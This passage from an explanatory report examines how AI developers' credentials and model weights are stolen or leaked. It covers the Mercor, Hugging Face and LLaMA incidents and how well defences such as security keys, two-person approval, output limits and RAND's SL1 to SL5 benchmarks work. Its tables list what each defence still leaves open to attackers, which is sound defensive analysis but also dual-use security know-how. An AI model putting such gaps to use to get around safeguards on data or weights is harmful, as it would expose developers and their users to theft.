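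Cathedral's agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, and the public accounts don't mention stolen credentials. The case doesn't belong in the table for that reason, but it shows that blocking credential theft would not be enough to keep a company's internal messages private. The two companies disagree about how serious the breach was, and both have something to gain. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the American government, and its founders include Marko Elez, who published the second xAI key.

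### Companies that hold other companies' secrets

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and runs small AI applications, called Spaces, for its users. Spaces often need keys to other services, which users store as "secrets" in their Hugging Face accounts. In 2024 the company detected unauthorised access to the platform and suspected that the intruder had read some of these secrets, according to its *Space secrets leak disclosure*. The company did not say how the intruder got in or how many users were affected.

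Hugging Face cancelled any of its own access tokens that it found among the secrets and told their owners. It could not cancel keys that other companies had issued, so it advised users to replace any keys or tokens themselves. Many people don't follow such advice, as Demir and colleagues found when they warned website owners. A thief could have kept using some of the keys long after Hugging Face had secured its platform.

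Mercor disclosed in late March 2026 that hackers had broken into its systems. The company recruits people with professional expertise to train and assess AI models, and its clients reportedly include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Futurism's *AI Exploitation*. It therefore has unpublished information about its clients' models.

The break-in at Mercor began with the altered versions of LiteLLM that TeamPCP released on 24 March. According to a blogger who writes as ajing (2026), a Mercor development system installed the package, and the malware collected server keys, cloud tokens and other secrets. The blogger says the intruders then copied data out, including a 211-gigabyte database with contractors' personal details, interview transcripts and settings for clients' projects. Mercor is not known to have confirmed this much detail, so the size and contents of the stolen data are best treated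 as claims.

Different groups may have altered LiteLLM and stolen data from Mercor, and some ransomware gangs divide their work in a similar way. Tom's Hardware attributes the theft to Lapsus$ and says the group chose Mercor deliberately. Uber blamed a group of the same name for its 2022 breach. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Several people whose information leaked have sued Mercor, and Meta paused its contracts with the company.

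Only two weeks passed between the release of the altered packages and the first unauthorised use of Mythos. The breaches at LiteLLM, Mercor and Anthropic were less closely linked than Tom's Hardware claims when it concludes that each caused the next. The Mercor data helped the group guess the model's address, but without the contractor's access they would presumably have been refused entry. The group might also have guessed the address without that data, since its members already searched GitHub and other sites for details of unreleased models.

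Even so, a thief can learn something useful about an AI developer without attacking it. Replacing every password on Anthropic's own systems in March would not have made the leaked address format secret again.

### Leaked weights and stolen weights

The best-known leaks of model weights did not require a stolen credential. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible, but Meta had already sent complete copies to many people outside the company, any of whom could have passed them on.

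In January 2024 someone uploaded an unreleased model from the French company Mistral to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer that had received early access. The uploaded version was a compressed copy of an older model. As with LLaMA, the developer had given the file to an outsider and had no technical way to stop a recipient from copying it, so MFA would not have prevented the leak.

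The closest public case to an outsider stealing model weights involves NovelAI, a much smaller company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In October 2022 it said someone had broken into its GitHub account and other repositories, and the weights of its image model soon spread online. NovelAI did not say publicly how the intruder got in, so a stolen credential is plausible but unconfirmed. The company had built the model on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the weights were worth far less than a frontier model's.

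The Mercor theft suggests that file size alone would not stop outsiders from stealing larger models. If the thieves did copy four terabytes in the week after the altered packages appeared, they averaged about 53 megabits a second. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take less than two days. However, a frontier developer probably watches its outgoing traffic more closely than Mercor did.

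Infobae argues that frontier developers protect their models much better than their offices. This is reasonable, since developers do restrict access to weights more than access to chat. Infobae also says that the defences around the models stopped the Hacktron and Cathedral intrusions, as well as an OpenAI engineer who was arrested and accused of hiding a recording device in a meeting room. But none of the three is known to have tried to take the weights, so these cases can't show whether the defences would have worked. Hacktron stopped as soon as it had proved its access to the code, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, and the engineer allegedly wanted to record conversations.

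### How much the lack of a known theft proves

The record so far is consistent with AI companies being fairly easy to break into and their weights being hard to steal. In the hypothetical attack chain at an AI developer, an attacker had a 70 percent chance of getting a foothold and a 2.1 percent chance of stealing the weights. Ten independent operations with those odds would produce about seven footholds, with an 81 percent chance that none of the operations stole the weights. A lack of stolen weights therefore doesn't contradict RAND's high scores for credential attacks, which count partial progress.

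A theft may also have happened without the public knowing. The lack of a public case should lower one's estimate more if a theft would have been likely to become public. If someone starts with a probability *p* that a theft has occurred, and thinks a theft would have become public with probability *d*, then learning that there is no public case should lower the estimate to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). The numbers in this table are only illustrations.

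| Chance that a theft would be public | New estimate if the first was 20% | New estimate if the first was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 15.8% | 42.9% |

The bottom row would apply if developers noticed half of all thefts and the public heard about half of those. In that case, the lack of a known theft should hardly change anyone's mind.

The top row applies to thieves who want attention or money. Leaking weights means publishing them, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both became public knowledge within days of the upload. An extortionist has to contact the victim, and often threatens to publish if the victim won't pay. The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that no such thief has taken a frontier model's weights.

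A state would have good reason to run a stolen model in secret. The developer would still have its own copy, so nothing would be missing. If the thief used a valid login, the records might show only an authorised employee reading a file. The theft could still be discovered later, for example through a defector or an intelligence agency that found the files on the thief's computers, but that could take years.

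Developers may also keep quiet about thefts they do detect. OpenAI's executives told employees about the 2023 intrusion that April, but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker had no connection to a foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security, and they did not tell the FBI. The public learned of the intrusion about 15 months later, when the two unnamed people spoke to *The New York Times*. A theft of weights would be harder to dismiss and more people would probably know about it, so it might leak sooner.

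Among the other cases, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mercor disclosed their own incidents. News of the remaining four cases in the table, which involve OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, came from outside researchers or unnamed people. Those three are also the companies in the table that build frontier models.

American law might not require a developer to disclose the theft of its model weights. Most breach-notification laws cover personal information, which model weights are not. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but it covers the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

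## Which defences stop which method, and what do they leave open?

A control that protects against fake login pages may do nothing about a key left in public code. Companies therefore combine controls that make credentials harder to steal or use with controls that limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential.

| Defence | What it stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Security key or passkey | False login pages, relayed codes and guessed passwords | Stealing a session after login; tricking someone into approving a malicious program |
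| Device-bound session | Using a copied session token on another computer | Working through the infected computer itself |
| Screening out common and leaked passwords | Most password spraying and credential stuffing | Guessing variations of an old password |
| Secret scanning | Publishing keys that have a recognisable format | Finding ordinary passwords, or keys in places nobody scans |
| Short-lived keys | Using old leaks | Using a key quickly, or taking over the system that issues new ones |
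| Stricter account recovery | Most callers who pose as an employee | Bribing or deceiving the staff who approve recovery |
| Staff training | A small share of clicks | Most phishing |
| Least privilege and few copies of the weights | Reaching the weights from an ordinary account | Targeting the few people who have access |
| Two-person approval | Acting with one stolen credential | Stealing two |
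| Limits on outgoing data | Copying the weights quickly | Copying them slowly, or stealing something small |
| Monitoring | Unusual activity, if someone responds in time | Activity that looks like the owner's normal work |

### Why a false page gets nothing from a security key

When an employee registers a security key with a site, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on a phone or laptop.

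At each login, the site sends a random challenge. The browser gives the device the address of the site it is connected to, and the device signs the challenge with the private key for that address. The site then checks the signature with the matching public key.

A fake page has a different address, so the device has no key for it and produces nothing that the real site would accept. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of guidelines revised in 2025, defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in). Typed codes can't qualify, because nothing links a code to the session where the employee types it.

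A less common method ties the login to the encrypted connection instead of the site's address. US federal employees' smart cards sign details of each connection, so an impostor can't reuse the signature on a different connection, even with a fraudulent certificate for the genuine site. NIST considers this method more secure but accepts both.

The guidelines also reject phone prompts that ask the user only to compare two codes and tap "approve", because people tap without comparing. The user must copy a code from one screen to the other. An employee who did not start a login has no code to enter, which would have made the repeated prompts in the Uber breach much less useful to the attacker. A caller posing as the IT department could still read the employee a code.

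A Google study published in 2019 compared how well several second factors stopped attacks on its own users. A code sent by text message blocked 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones. A prompt on the user's phone blocked 99 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 90 percent of targeted ones, and security keys blocked every attack of both kinds. Phishing pages that relay codes have since become common, so codes and prompts may do worse today.

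Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 that MFA of any kind cut the risk of compromise by more than 99 percent, and by 98.6 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. They did not assign MFA at random, so part of the difference may be because account owners who use MFA are more careful. Most attacks on ordinary accounts are also automated and take little effort, so MFA would probably reduce the risk less against a determined attacker.

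A security key protects an account only if the attacker can't choose an easier way to log in. If the login page offers to text a login code to anyone without their key, the attacker can choose that option too. Passkeys that sync between a user's devices add another route, through the cloud account that syncs them. NIST allows synced passkeys, but not at its highest level of assurance.

### Protecting the session after login

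A device-bound session extends the same idea beyond the login page. The browser creates a private key in the computer's security chip, and the site regularly checks that the browser still has it. Someone who copies the session token to another computer or buys it in an infostealer log doesn't have the chip, so they can't pass the check and the token soon stops working.

This doesn't protect the infected computer itself, because malware there can send requests through the employee's own browser. Requiring a touch of the security key before each important action makes that harder. Starting at SL2, the second of its five security levels, RAND would require staff who work with the weights to use a hardware key for every interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds.

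An attacker could then use a stolen session for sensitive work for only about a minute. But an engineer might have to touch her key as often as once a minute. Malware could also wait for a genuine touch and act straight after it.

### Better passwords and fewer guesses

NIST requires at least 15 characters for a password used on its own, and at least eight for one used with MFA. Whenever someone sets a password, the service must check it against a list of common, expected and leaked ones. The guidelines forbid rules that demand capitals or digits, as well as regular forced changes unless there is evidence of compromise.

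RAND's 2024 benchmarks conflict with NIST's guidance on passwords. The SL1 benchmark suggests at least eight characters with a number and mixed capitalisation, a rule that a guessable password such as "Summer2026!" satisfies. The example rules at SL2 include replacing passwords every several months. NIST's guidance better fits the evidence on password guessing, because people follow rules like RAND's in predictable ways.

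Screening will usually miss a new variation on someone's leaked password, because NIST tells services to compare the whole password with the list. NIST also requires services to disable a password after no more than 100 consecutive failures, but Li and Wang's model found a second password for a quarter of ordinary users within 100 guesses. Services should also disregard earlier failures once the owner logs in, so an attacker may get another batch of guesses after each genuine login.

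NIST set the limit at 100 partly with six-digit codes in mind. A hundred random guesses at such a code have a 0.01 percent chance of success. Passwords that people choose are far easier to guess, so a service that relies on them has good reason to set a lower limit, which NIST permits.

To protect passwords if the password file is stolen, NIST recommends scrambling the output of the slow hash again with a secret key and storing that key separately, preferably in protected hardware. A thief who has only the file can't test any guesses, even against a weak password. The protection fails if the thief also gets the key.

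### Finding keys and making them expire

Secret scanners look for text in the format of a known key, such as the fixed letters with which many API keys begin. Scanning code before publication can stop a leak. If a scanner finds a key in code that is already published, the owner has to revoke it before anyone else who has found it can use it. Ordinary passwords are harder to recognise because they have no fixed format. Scanners have to cover chats and tickets as well as code.

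A scan achieves little unless someone then cancels the key, which many of the website owners whom Demir and colleagues warned did not do.

Short-lived keys solve part of this problem because they expire even if everyone forgets about them. The master key that let attackers into LiteLLM in October 2026 would have been useless if it had expired after a day. But the same attackers began testing stolen Amazon credentials within hours, so even a one-day key can give a thief enough time.

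Programs that use short-lived keys must be able to request new ones automatically, so an attacker who controls such a program may be able to request them too. LastPass's replacement of its storage keys failed for a similar reason.

### The help desk

Strong logins make account recovery more attractive to attackers. NIST advises organisations to encourage each user to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that someone who loses one can use the other instead of calling the help desk. If an employee has a spare security key, the help desk also has good reason to distrust a caller who claims to be her and says she has no key.

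A company can also require the help desk to call back on a number it already has, or to get approval from the employee's manager, before registering a new device. These checks delay an employee who really is locked out. A good imitation of the employee's voice might persuade the person on the telephone, and NIST forbids voice comparison as a biometric check.

NIST also requires a record of when an account gains a new device or key, and recommends recording where the request came from. These records can help investigators find other accounts that the same attacker took over, but they can't prevent a fraudulent recovery.

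### How much does phishing training help?

The best evidence on training comes from a randomised experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian healthcare organisation. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly phishing simulations sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. The organisation assigned each employee to one of five groups. When employees clicked a link, those in the control group saw an error page, and each of the other four groups saw a different kind of training.

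Across the ten emails, an average of about 13.8 percent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 percent of the trained groups. The difference was statistically significant but matters little to an attacker in practice. If 20 people receive an email, training reduces the chance that at least one of them clicks from about 95 to 92 percent.

The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8 percent clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. A company that sends an easy test after a hard one could therefore see its click rate fall sharply and wrongly credit the training.

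One problem is that simulations train only employees who click. About 10 percent did so in a typical month, but 56 percent clicked at least once over the eight months. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter.

People who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click a phishing link later. Ho and colleagues warn that this may reflect the kind of person who finishes the training. They also found no significant link between how recently someone had taken the organisation's compulsory annual security course and whether they clicked.

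Older research gave more encouraging results, but much of it tested students in laboratories or lacked a control group. An earlier 15-month trial with 14,000 corporate employees found no benefit and some evidence of harm. The San Diego experiment tested hospital staff, and AI researchers might respond differently. It measured clicks, so it doesn't show whether training makes people report suspicious messages sooner, which could protect colleagues who haven't opened them.

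### Fewer people with access, and two to approve

The remaining defences assume that an attacker will eventually get a working credential. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the permissions their work requires. At SL1, RAND expects a few broad roles, such as engineering and human resources. At SL2, the security team regularly removes permissions that people no longer need, and from SL3 nobody keeps permanent access to the weights.

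The number of copies of the weights matters because one forgotten copy can make the protection of the others useless. Under the SL2 benchmark, researchers may make copies on servers, but the company must either prevent badly protected copies or regularly search for them. From SL3 up, the company keeps the weights in a few central places and researchers can't make their own copies.

With two-person approval, an attacker needs more than one stolen login. RAND's SL3 benchmark would allow 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. The next table shows how much a second approval would help if any two people in a group could approve an action and an attacker had a 1 percent chance of compromising each person.

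| People with access | Chance of getting at least one credential | Chance of getting at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Reducing the group from 100 people to 20 makes an attacker about 3.5 times less likely to get one credential and about 16 times less likely to get two. Reducing the group and requiring two credentials are therefore stronger together. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which would not be true if everyone's laptop had the same infected program.

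LiteLLM's attacker got past two-person approval by stealing tokens from two engineers. RAND deals with this at SL4 by requiring a wait of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. An attacker could otherwise use one employee's computer to propose a change and another's to approve it while both slept. The delay gives colleagues time to notice, but it also holds up urgent repairs.

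### Limits on how much data can leave

At SL3, RAND would let approved researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, as long as little data can leave it. In one example, each researcher can take out a gigabyte a month. At that rate, a thief would need about 83 years to copy a terabyte with one researcher's login, or 20 months with all 50 accounts in the example.

The thief might not need the whole terabyte. A model compressed to four bits per weight still works fairly well, and part of a model might be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file. Stealing a tenth would take about eight years with one account, or two months with 50.

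This quota conflicts with another of the benchmark's examples, which caps total output at 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For a terabyte of weights, the cap is ten gigabytes, which a single researcher could use up in ten months.

At SL4, the limit covers every connection to where the developer stores the weights, and RAND would build it into the hardware, for example with a cable that can carry only so much data. An administrator's password can't raise a hardware limit, so this is one of the few defences that would hold even if the attacker had every credential in the company.

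Limiting output could sharply reduce how many conversations a model can handle. RAND's example for SL4 allows yearly output equal to 5 percent of the weights' size. For a terabyte model, that is about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens a second at four bytes each. If each conversation uses 50 tokens a second, one copy of the model could hold only about eight conversations at once. A developer could run many copies with separate limits, but a thief could then take a different part of the weights from each.

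RAND acknowledges that choosing the threshold for output limits needs more research. Some of its experts thought the limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. They were discussing model weights, but no practical limit would stop someone from taking a research idea that fits in ten kilobytes.

### Noticing the thief

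RAND's SL1 benchmark includes a log of who opened the weights. By SL3, RAND wants software to look for unusual traffic and people to check a sample of sensitive activity. At SL4, any communication that doesn't match a short list of well-understood behaviour raises an alert. Hardware also prevents anyone from editing the logs, because an attacker with an administrator's credentials could otherwise erase the evidence.

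A developer can also set a trap, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open. Opening it is suspicious even when the person has logged in with a valid password. However, many of the experts RAND consulted doubted that such traps work.

Monitoring is only as good as the response, and at LastPass one alert went to the wrong people.

### What the five levels ask of researchers

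Each of RAND's levels includes all the measures of the levels below it. The table gives the main additions that concern credentials and access.

| Level | Main additions | Cost to staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Ordinary MFA, single sign-on, no shared accounts | An extra step at login |
| SL2 | Hardware keys for work on the weights, a managed store for encryption keys | Frequent touches of the key; no weights on laptops |
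| SL3 | Temporary permissions, two-person approval, restricted ways of using the weights | Waiting for security reviews; replacing familiar tools |
| SL4 | Long random passwords and keys, a day's wait for sensitive changes, hardware limits on output | Slower work; no phones near the weights |
| SL5 | Nobody works on the system alone, and nobody can recover a lost key | Permanent loss of data if a key disappears; longer outages |

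The move to SL3 may be the most noticeable for researchers. SL3 forbids reading the full weights outside an isolated network, and much popular software for debugging or studying models needs to read them. The benchmark also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4 the team grows to about 100 and can overrule product managers and the company's leaders.

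The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, especially over measures that would damage productivity and collaboration. RAND suggests that better interfaces could reduce this conflict, because researchers who can work without reading the weights have less reason to resist losing direct access to them.

Research know-how is harder to protect in this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five parallel levels for it, based on dividing information so that fewer people know a complete method. The first two levels add little work. The third adds formal rules for classifying data and separate network zones, and the top two could restrict researchers' travel and communication. A company may choose a high level for its weights and a low one for its ideas, which would let researchers keep talking freely but make the ideas they discuss easier to steal.

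### What AI developers say they do

In 2024, RAND found that developers' published safety policies had not yet set out concrete plans for security. Developers became more specific in 2025. That May, Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on outgoing data. It designed them mainly to stop non-state attackers.

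OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks are harder to compare with that statement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists the kinds of controls the company expects around its most capable models, including independent audits. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Outsiders can see from a recommended level what a developer considers appropriate, but not whether its own systems meet it.

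Under RAND's benchmarks, an accredited outside company tests the system from SL2 onward. At SL3, the testers are an elite team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and working employee credentials. Those credentials let the team test what happens after phishing has succeeded.

The Hacktron and Cathedral break-ins in 2026 were outside checks of a kind, but neither tested Anthropic's claims about two-person approval and outgoing data.

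### Are stronger logins enough against a state?

The case for strong logins is that states exploit weak ones when they can. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an account without MFA. If every account had required a security key, the service would have needed another way in, which may have taken more resources or carried a greater risk of discovery. States also have to choose among targets, so they may pass over a harder one for an easier one.

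The counterargument is that a state has many other methods. If a company stopped all four kinds of credential attack and updated its software promptly, a lone professional's best alternative among those compared earlier would be to exploit an unknown software flaw. That method has a feasibility score of 2 out of 5 for a lone professional and 5 for a standard state operation.

States can also get an agent hired. RAND scores this method 3 for standard state operations and 5 for top-priority ones, but only 1 for criminal gangs. A planted employee logs in with her own security key, so the key doesn't stop her. Recruiting an existing employee can have the same result, and the recruiter can hide that they work for a state. For example, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help a stranger who claims to want to slow it down.

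RAND's experts disagreed widely about which defences would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures could protect weights against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The first group meant the whole SL3 benchmark, which adds restricted access, monitoring and protection against insiders to strong logins.

RAND concluded in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It judged SL5 impossible at the time, partly because developers would need specialised hardware that could run a model without releasing its weights. On this view, security keys are still useful against states because they remove some of the easiest attacks, but a developer that expects to be the target of a top-priority operation also has to keep the weights out of reach of people who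 can log in.
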